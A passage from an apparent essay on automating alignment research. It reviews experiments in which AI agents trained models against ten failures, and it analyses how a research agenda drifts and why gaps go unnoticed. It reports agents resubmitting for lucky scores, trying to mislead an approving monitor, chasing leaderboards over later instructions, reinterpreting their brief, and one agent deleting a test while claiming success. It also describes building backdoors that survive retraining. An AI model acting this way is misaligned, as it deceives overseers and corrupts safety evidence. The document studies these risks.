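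An AI monitor then reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or learns from a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checks that the code does what the mini-paper describes. If both approve, the agent trains the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scores it. The result goes to a forum that all five agents can read, and the next round begins. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

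The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program calculates the share $c$ of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes, then takes the geometric mean of the $k$ shares:

$$S = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but makes no progress on a third scores zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. An agent therefore can't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The program also rejects methods that significantly damage the model's general knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions.

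The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

These are strong results for half an hour of training, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because it can reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

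The researchers also tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst response from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, so the later improvements in the benchmark score did not measurably change the model's behaviour in these conversations. The results were much the same for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The researchers ran this comparison on only those two failures.

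In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But Sonnet had been improving its data against this audit, while Anthropic's own training has to address many more than ten failures.

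### Against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team carried out these ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

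The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them. An agent whose method scored zero because it failed on one benchmark could read the result and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some of the ideas for those three might have needed only a small correction.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents.

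Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. The first number is an average of the best results from several runs, and the second is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, and the two worked in nearly the same way. Both used the model's own honest answers as examples to train it to give the answer it would give without any pressure. At least on this failure, the agents seem to have gained more from being able to refine an idea than from starting with a better one.

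The agents had a clearer advantage in cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for a researcher to spend eight hours on one idea. The agents' figure excludes the cost of graphics processors.

### Does a human starting point help?

The most important test of delegation compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Everything else was the same. In the guided runs, the agents first had to carry out the human idea faithfully and measure how well it worked. They could then change it, combine it with other ideas, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both kinds of run reached similar scores.

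This is evidence that agents don't need an experienced researcher to choose their first method, at least for problems like these. There were about four runs of each kind per failure, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the researcher's guidance. The unguided agents also had a survey of methods that people had published, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. If the researchers and the agents got their ideas from the same papers, the researchers' ideas may often have been close to what the agents would have tried anyway.

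This result is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which giving agents directions helped a lot, because the two experiments changed different things. In the weak-to-strong experiment, each of the nine agents had a different direction, which kept them from all pursuing the same approach. In the 30 guided runs, all the agents in a team received the same human idea. Those runs test whether a human idea leads to a better final score than the agents' own choice, but not whether a team benefits from starting in several places. A team may do better with nine different ideas than with one shared idea, even if a person's idea is no better than an agent's.

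In a smaller test that combined the two, Chen and colleagues compared three types of team on jailbreaks, running each type seven times. Teams had no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each of their five agents. Teams with five ideas started with a more varied search, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families of methods (1.9 bits of entropy), compared with 2.8 (1.5 bits) for teams with one shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, little more than a single family, and their final scores were similar.

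So different starting points don't always help. They may help more when the obvious approach is a poor one. In the first experiment, the undirected agents settled on self-training and got stuck well below the other team. In the second, the literature on jailbreaks may already have led every team to something that worked. Luck is another possible explanation, because Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind. Neither experiment shows that a person needs to choose the directions, because nobody tested whether a random draw, like the one that spread out agents choosing AI safety projects, would have worked as well as the researchers' list.

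### One method for each failure

In the ten-failure experiment, agents working on the same failure mostly settled on one way of training. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On two failures, however, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through because it was scoring better.

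This convergence had little visible effect on the scores, which kept rising across the ten failures while variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. But the best result on sycophancy closed only 26% of the gap, the least of any failure. If nearly every attempt uses the same technique, a low score may reflect the limits of that technique, though this can't be the whole explanation because the models and benchmarks also differed between failures.

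Chen and colleagues then tested whether agents could find something less obvious. They repeated the search on two failures, sycophancy and power seeking, and let an agent train a model only if an AI judge found its idea surprising enough. This raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively.

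The effect on performance was mixed. For power seeking, the new method did about as well on the benchmarks and made the model much safer in the Petri conversations. For sycophancy, it did better on the benchmarks but worse in the conversations, where the model was barely better than before training. There was only one run for each failure, so the results show that agents can leave the usual approach when they have to, but not how often doing so helps.

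Restricting the choice of method can greatly reduce agents' progress. In another test on sycophancy, the researchers allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The agents then closed between 4.5% and 6% of the gap, depending on what data they could use, compared with 26.4% when they could choose the training method. These were also single runs, but the difference is large, which is a good reason to let agents choose the method once people have chosen the problem.

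### How often the agents cheated

An AI monitor read the full record of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved each method. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

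The monitor could find only cheating that left signs in the record. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but future models might not. The low rate of cheating may also depend on this setup, in which the agents couldn't read the hidden data and a monitor had to approve their code before it ran.

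### What people had already decided

People chose the ten failures, the models that showed them and the benchmarks that measured them. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it, and left out benchmarks on which the model was already nearly perfect. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the question, both models, the datasets and the PGR as the goal. Clark's claim that suggesting directions was the only meaningful role left to a person in that work leaves out these choices.

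The usefulness of the agents' results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. On the benchmarks a team hadn't seen, its best method made almost no difference on average. The agents were as free to choose methods as before, but they no longer produced a general solution because people had given them too narrow a goal.

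People also had to anticipate how an agent could raise its score in the wrong way. In a week-long run on all ten problems at once, with a larger model, the best acceptable attempt scored 21.6 points. Another attempt scored 48, the highest of the run, but it had made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers had expected this and added a check for it beforehand. Without that check, the agents would have chosen a less helpful model as their best result.

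An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the deciding factor as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later version refers to benchmarks specified in advance, and its title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized". The new wording is more accurate because fallible people had to choose the benchmarks. The researchers also say their results may not extend to tasks that are hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that, on such tasks, people may approve work that contains serious errors.

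Chen and colleagues' main warning about the choice of problem is that some failures have no benchmark. A failure may be too new for anyone to have built one, or so rare in today's models that nobody thought it worth measuring, and it could still become dangerous in a more capable model. Agents that work by raising a score would have no score to raise. Other failures may appear only after a model has been working for days, so each test would be slow and expensive. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

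They propose training a model to predict what new failures the next generation of AI systems will have, based on the failures of earlier generations. They also suggest software that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. This software would let people hand a problem to agents sooner after noticing it, but someone would still have to notice it first.

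## How can a research agenda drift from what people wanted?

In Anthropic's experiments, people set the problems and benchmarks, and the runs ended within days. An agent that directs research for months has more opportunity to drift from its purpose, through steps that each look sensible. It may pursue a score instead of the purpose behind it, keep extending its own earlier work, or gradually reinterpret its brief. Researchers have seen AI agents do all three, though mostly within single projects. It may also favour questions that are easy to measure over important ones, but the best evidence for this comes from studies of people, so applying it to AI-run programmes is still an inference.

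### From the purpose to the score

Suppose a team wants a model that is honest with users. The team can't measure honesty directly, so it measures how often the model stands by a correct answer when a user objects. Agents try changes to the training and keep those that raise the score. At first, most of these changes also make the model more honest. Once the easy improvements run out, the quickest way to raise the score may be to make the model never change its mind, even when the user is right. From then on, the agents may keep raising the score without making the model more honest.

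This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants. In the regressional variant, the highest score is partly luck, so the winner is worse than it looks. In the extremal variant, score and quality rise together over the usual range but not at the extremes, as with the model that never changes its mind. In the causal variant, score and quality are correlated, but neither causes the other. Honest models may give fewer compliments, for instance, but removing compliments doesn't make a model honest. In the adversarial variant, an agent deliberately looks for the gap between score and quality. Research reviewed in the *Vocabulary* suggests that this gap widens as agents optimise harder, whatever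 their intentions.

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined three of its own automated projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the score. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, to a shared code repository, and could read each other's work. Software scored every submission on a hidden test and posted the score on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

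The team used check-ins to follow what the agents were doing. Partway through the run, it copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy to describe its current goal in its own words. It also asked whether the agent would behave differently if there were no other workers, no leaderboard and no single winner. Another model then rated how well the agent's answers and behaviour matched the researcher's intention, from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome).

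The team acknowledges that an agent could lie in a check-in. The question about competition also hints at what the researchers suspect, which may influence the answer. The check-ins are most useful for deciding which parts of the record to read, because the submissions show what an agent actually did.

The least successful run had the vaguest task. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting its opinions by talking to it. AI judges scored the drafts. The agents soon found that the scores were noisy, with the same text receiving 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so they began resubmitting identical drafts in the hope of a lucky score. This works well on a leaderboard that keeps each agent's best result. If one copy has a 10% chance of beating the record, ten copies have a 65% chance. After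 about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

The team intervened three times. First, it asked the agents to try something new, and they made slightly larger changes to the wording. It then changed the scoring weights. The agents worked out that half of the score now came from a simulated debate, ran practice debates on their own models, and concluded that this score was noisy too. Finally, the team gave them a draft that a human researcher had been writing, which they submitted and which scored poorly. After each intervention, the agents went back to resubmitting. The team thinks the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score over the later requests to do good research.

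A second run of this task used a different model, lasted longer and had no interventions, but the agents behaved in much the same way. One agent returned to research after a restart cleared its conversation, and collected data from an online forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and immediately went back to trying to raise its score. The team notes that fixing the conclusion of the blog post in advance may have encouraged this behaviour by suggesting to the agents that accuracy didn't matter.

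Score-chasing was harder to spot in a run that went well. The task was to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but the check-ins led the team to three exceptions. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the practice test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to benefit from noise, and wrote in its check-in that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The three did little damage to the overall result, but a researcher relying on the score would have missed what they did.

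### A run without a useful score

In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the score stopped being useful. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The backdoor had to survive further training on unrelated data without making the model less capable. Researchers build such backdoors to study whether safety training can remove hidden behaviour.

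The agents' methods reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the score no longer separated good methods from better ones. Several agents independently designed harder tests and improved their methods against them. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random further training doesn't remove. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new group also concluded that the original test was too easy, built stronger ones and tried equivalent strategies.

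The team interprets this as the agents pursuing the purpose of the task because they had no score left to pursue. This is plausible, but the three tasks differed in other ways. Whether a backdoor survives retraining has a clear answer that an agent can check, but nobody had a reliable test for the blog post. A better comparison would run the same task with and without a score that agents could still improve.

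The six-day projects by Kirgis and colleagues had no numerical target either, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped those the evidence didn't support. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent caught it each time. But experts rejected both papers, so removing the numerical target may prevent reward hacking without producing good research.

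Even the backdoor run was difficult to verify, because the agents' descriptions of their work became steadily harder to understand. The team reports that this happens in every run. One title from late in the backdoor run included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". The quantity of text adds to the problem. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. That assumes the agents write almost constantly, but even a small fraction of that amount would be too much to check by hand.

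### From important questions to measurable ones

An agenda can drift even if every score is honest. One example is the agent that gradually moves its computing from deception to invented citations, which are easier to count. The following numbers are made up for illustration. Work on citations (A) has a measured progress of 0.8 per round but a true value of 0.3. Work on deception (B) has a measured progress of 0.4 and a true value of 0.7. After each round, the agent multiplies each direction's share of the effort by the exponential of its measured progress, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the current shares, the new share for A is

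$$s_A' = \frac{s_A e^{0.8}}{s_A e^{0.8} + s_B e^{0.4}}$$

The ratio of A to B therefore grows by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, each round.

| Round | Share of effort on A | Average measured progress | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.75 | 0.35 |

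No single step looks wrong, because the agent never moves more than ten percentage points of its effort at once, and always towards the direction that has made more measurable progress. People who see only the measured progress will think the programme is improving. If they discovered the true values after round five and the agent used those from then on, it would take another five rounds to return to an even split.

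The same rule would improve the agenda if the research direction with the most measured progress were also the most valuable one. Progress on citations would also probably slow as the easy gains ran out, which would slow the shift. The illustration shows how drift can happen, but not how fast it would happen in practice.

People have a similar tendency, called the streetlight effect after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that accurate information can make a group less likely to find the best project. In the paper's model, people choose in two rounds among projects of low, medium or high value, and several people can benefit fully from the same project. Before the second round, everyone learns the value of each project chosen in the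 first.

Suppose, again for illustration, that five people face five projects, each of which has a 50% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. If they know nothing else, they try different projects, which gives each of them 3.5 on average in the first round. In the second round, they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 8.2 on average, for a total of 11.7 each. They have a 67% chance of finding a project worth 10.

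Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one of the projects is worth 5. Choosing it twice guarantees a total of 10. Someone who explored alone would expect 3.5 in the first round and 6 in the second, for a total of 9.5. Each person therefore does better by taking the known project, so nobody explores. The average total falls from 11.7 to 10, and the group never finds a project worth 10.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with groups of people in an online experiment. Revealing a medium-value project reduced the groups' earnings by 5% and made them 56% less likely to find the best outcome. Revealing a low-value project made no significant difference, and revealing a high-value one helped.

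The same pattern appeared in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than for those where early work had found only unpromising genes. Finding a moderately promising gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. To account for other differences between diseases, the researchers also ran an analysis based on genes shared with mice, which scientists may examine earlier or later because they are cheaper to study. This analysis supported the same conclusion.

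AI agents that share a leaderboard have the kind of information that produces this effect in people. However, the people in the model neglect exploration because the burden falls on whoever explores, while everyone benefits. A laboratory that owns all its agents could avoid this problem by telling some of them to explore. It is still at risk if it rewards each agent separately or, as in the illustration, moves effort towards whatever has already shown results.

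Evidence also comes from scientists who use AI tools. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and work shifted towards areas with plentiful data. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Most of these tools were older forms of machine learning that need large datasets, and people still chose the questions. The study therefore shows how a tool can influence what people work on, but not how AI agents would choose problems.

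### Does automation favour capabilities over alignment?

Lermen similarly argues that, across AI research as a whole, automation will speed up work on improving models' capabilities much more than work on making them behave as intended. Capability research has tests with clear answers. The best models' scores on one test of repairing software rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Agents can use such tests to improve, and developers can use them to train better agents. A more capable model can then do faster research, so the gains compound.

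The properties people want from an aligned model, such as honesty or not seeking power, are harder to define and score than coding ability. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. A badly behaved model might pass a behaviour test by recognising it, which wouldn't help a weak coding model pass a good coding test. There is also no agreed answer to some alignment questions, such as how a model should act when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

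A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that revenue or chip production can eventually show whether capability research has worked, whereas judging alignment depends on fallible people. Capability researchers can also usually recover from a failure and try again, which might not be possible after a serious alignment failure.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he accepts that some alignment research is hard to evaluate, but points out that people can check other results by experiment or formal proof. He proposes automating a great deal of this checkable work first, then using the results to help automate work on the conceptual questions safely. Experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which agents reduced ten measurable alignment failures, show that agents can already do this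 kind of checkable work.

Leaving alignment research to humans wouldn't solve Lermen's problem either. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, safety work would then fall further behind unless developers held back capability work.

Lermen's argument is therefore a better reason to protect alignment's share of the effort than to stop automating it. Carlsmith's plan still depends on the checkable work helping with the rest. If it doesn't, the plan itself could produce the drift in the illustration, with more and more effort going to failures that have benchmarks. Lermen's evidence is about how easy each kind of work is to score, not how much agents have sped up either one, so the difference in speed remains a prediction.

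### From open questions to extensions of earlier work

A research agenda can drift when an agent keeps building on one good result. The agent makes a small change, keeps it if it helps, and repeats. Its record of experiments fills with variations on the same idea, and it reads that record before deciding what to try next. Each extension is easier to propose and more likely to work than a new direction, so the agent may never return to the original question and look for other ways to answer it.

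*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed a single agent for about ten weeks as it ran roughly one hundred experiments to design an image-recognition model. The agent kept a change if it improved on the best design so far and otherwise restored the previous version. On the first set of images, accuracy rose by about 27 percentage points, and the first change the agent kept accounted for 80% of this gain. In a later stretch of 29 experiments, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points each.

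In the second and third phases, every experiment extended the current best design. The agent never returned to an earlier design, even during long periods without progress. Without prompting, it never chose several of the directions listed in its brief, such as having the model learn from a larger one. Near the end, it repeatedly acknowledged the problem in its notes and wrote that it needed a "fundamentally different" approach, but then proposed another variation on the same design. After a bold experiment failed, it made only cautious proposals for several turns.

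Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this on the rule for keeping changes, which gave the agent no way to develop two designs in parallel or combine two ideas that had each failed alone. When people gave the same agent access to research papers and permission to change the code more freely, the share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, so at least part of its earlier caution came from its working conditions. The researchers attribute its retreat after failures and its habit of relying on well-known papers to the agent itself. The study covered one agent on one problem, with no human doing the same work for comparison.

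*Fork-and-Flush* provides evidence that an agent's own history helps keep it on the same ideas. Partway through a run, the researchers started four copies of the agent with all of its files but none of its earlier conversation. Each copy worked for a short time, and the run continued from the one with the best score. Across 13 tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary run with the same total budget. The best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 0.54.

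On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tried the two parts of the method separately. Clearing the conversation without making copies raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55. Since the agent kept its files, the earlier conversation must have been hurting its performance. Copying without clearing the conversation reached 0.57, and the full method reached 0.71.

In all these experiments, people set the goal and the agents extended their own earlier methods. The results suggest but do not show that an agent choosing its own questions would also keep extending its earlier questions. Agents that start from recent papers do already tend to stay close to those papers.

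### From the original brief to a new reading of it

A long project produces more text than a model can consider at once, so the software around the agent shortens the earlier parts of the conversation, and details of the original instructions may disappear. The agent then relies more on its recent work to understand its task. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that is supposed to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models but, through a series of reasonable steps, ends up building benchmarks for how to word prompts.

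The first experiments on this kind of goal drift used simulated stock trading. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told agents either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then used news articles and emails to press the agents towards the other goal, without telling them to change. The drift score compares these runs with ones that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned goal when there was no pressure and 60% when there was, the score is 0.2.

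When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly in every model when the instructions also called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative. These were 2024 models, and newer ones do much better on the same test.

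*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in models from 2025 after 30 simulated quarters of similar pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal in all the trading tests. A research agent often inherits a predecessor's notes and half-finished experiments, so it could inherit drift in a similar way.

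In another test, agents had to reduce emissions first and then switch to maximising profit. After taking over from the weaker model, most newer models recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A research programme could similarly start the right projects without closing those that no longer serve its purpose. However, trading in a simulation is much simpler than research. Menon and colleagues also found that the effect of inherited history varied considerably when they moved the test to a hospital emergency room.

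In the two projects by Kirgis and colleagues, agents departed from their instructions during actual research. Both agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach but later ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit for their papers. One also changed the research question. Its task was to design a method for detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed in character. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began arguing that no such method could exist, and it wrote a paper defending that claim. An expert on the problem called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the change.

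Original instructions don't always lose influence over a long task. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) examined agents that are told a user's circumstances at the start and then research a report without further contact. Agents working for different users often investigated similar broad questions, yet their final recommendations clearly reflected each user's circumstances. An agent whose searches look generic may still be working on the right problem. Arcadia Impact's agents had the opposite problem with the blog post, because they followed their original instruction so closely that later corrections had no lasting effect.

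### When a changed agenda is good science

Researchers often improve a project by changing its question. An experiment may show that the original question rested on a false assumption, or that another question matters more. An agent therefore needs to be able to change its agenda to do research well.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes comparing each new question with the original and raising a warning when the two differ too much. Someone then has to find out why the question changed. The change is legitimate if the accumulated evidence shows that the original question was badly posed, but it is drift if the new question merely fits the work the agent was already doing.

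The backdoor run passes this test because the agents had evidence that the original measure no longer distinguished between methods, and the harder tests served the same purpose. The agent that declared a detection method impossible fails it. Its failures were a good reason to doubt the six approaches it had tried, but they gave little evidence about others, and the new question happened to turn its existing results into a finished paper.

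An agent that changes its research question can usually produce a plausible reason afterward, so the reason alone is weak evidence that the change was justified. The case for the change is stronger if someone who knows the original purpose and the new evidence, but has no stake in the work already done, would also choose the new question. Even then, the people who set the purpose should make the decision.

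## Why are mistakes in choosing alignment problems hard to notice?

People can correct a research agenda only if they notice that something is wrong with it. A badly run experiment leaves code and data that someone can check. If an agent never studies an important question, there is nothing to check, and the agenda may look complete to everyone who reads it.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when it looked for cases in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and found three incidents. Only while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did Anthropic discover that the search had missed a set of transcripts,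 which contained a fourth incident. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The first three incidents were all real, so checking them again would not have revealed the fourth.

### From proxies to a safety assessment

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that even if the agents doing automated alignment research aren't trying to deceive anyone, their research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe.

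The argument starts from a common plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Before deploying a new agent, people need an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred agents with an estimated risk of 1% should turn out to be scheming. If the new agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

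Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its threat modelling (its account of what could go wrong) is sufficient. That claim is true only if nobody has overlooked an important danger, so it depends on earlier decisions about what to study.

Nobody can measure alignment directly, because it would be reckless to give a powerful system a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

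Someone has to decide how much a good result on a proxy reveals about alignment. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers would help if they made only random mistakes, but reviewers who share a bias may all approve the same bad conclusion.

In a footnote, the paper lists steering a body of research as another task that is hard to supervise. Steering means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. This is the part of the argument most directly about problem selection, but the paper says little more about it. AI systems have also had trouble with parts of this task. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task before its release in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus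 on and which information to prioritise.

### When people become a funding body

In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people set the targets and the main research directions. Agents work towards those targets, and people combine the results into a safety assessment. Anthropic's experiments on ten measurable alignment failures belong to this stage.

Later, agents invent research paradigms and metrics, propose directions within them, and write more and more of the safety assessment. People evaluate the results, steer the research at a high level, and allocate resources. The paper compares their role to that of a funding body assessing the results of a research grant.

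A funding body can reject a bad project, but it mostly chooses among the projects that people propose. If no agent proposes to study a danger, the people in charge have to think of it themselves, which may get harder as the agents' work moves away from familiar concepts.

Agents that invent metrics can affect the research agenda for a long time. If an agent defines an honest model as one that never states a falsehood, other agents working to improve the score have no reason to study models that mislead people by leaving things out. The paper warns that a flaw in such a metric would carry over into all later research that uses it.

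### Why gaps in an AI's agenda may be harder to spot

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to find in research done by AI: optimisation pressure, unfamiliar mistakes, correlated errors, the volume of work, and arguments that people can't follow. They mainly discuss research results, but the same reasons apply to the choice of questions.

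Training agents to produce work that people approve of creates optimisation pressure to fix only the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent's first research agendas leave out twenty important questions, and reviewers would notice fifteen of these gaps. Their feedback teaches the agent to include those fifteen questions. Its agendas are now much better, but reviewers can't see the five remaining gaps, so they may trust the agendas too much.

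Agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and announced that it had converted the tests. Anyone who looked only at the remaining tests would have found nothing wrong.

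Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. The paper gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Unfamiliar mistakes could also affect which questions an agent chooses. Reviewers know to check a human's agenda for fashionable topics and pet theories, but they might not think to check whether an agent's working conditions influenced its questions, as resource limits may have done in one of Fujimura's runs.

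Copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things because they share weights and training. If five human research groups each have a 30% chance of overlooking a question, and their choices are independent, all five will overlook it only 0.2% of the time. Five copies of a model that always make the same choices will all overlook it 30% of the time. Human groups read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so the real difference is smaller.

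Gaps are harder to see in a larger body of research. If 1% of 10,000 studies are faulty, a reviewer who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one faulty study. But the reviewer can't tell from that sample whether a question is missing from the other 9,700. A keyword search could check this in seconds, but only for a question the reviewer had already thought of.

Finally, an agent may have reasons for its choices that people can't follow. In the weak-to-strong experiment, researchers could accept a method they found "alien" because it produced a high score. If an agent used unfamiliar concepts to argue that a question was urgent, no score would show whether it was right. People could reject the question and perhaps miss something important, or accept it on trust.

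### A hundred studies worth five

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer before anyone studies it. Each paper's result is always favourable if the agent is harmless, and mistakenly favourable 30% of the time if it is scheming. If the mistakes are independent, a scheming agent gets ten favourable results with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. After ten favourable papers, the probability that the agent is scheming is also about six in a million.

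Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten papers will clear any agent. Each paper can still have an error rate of 30%, but a scheming agent now passes all ten about 10% of the time. The remaining risk is

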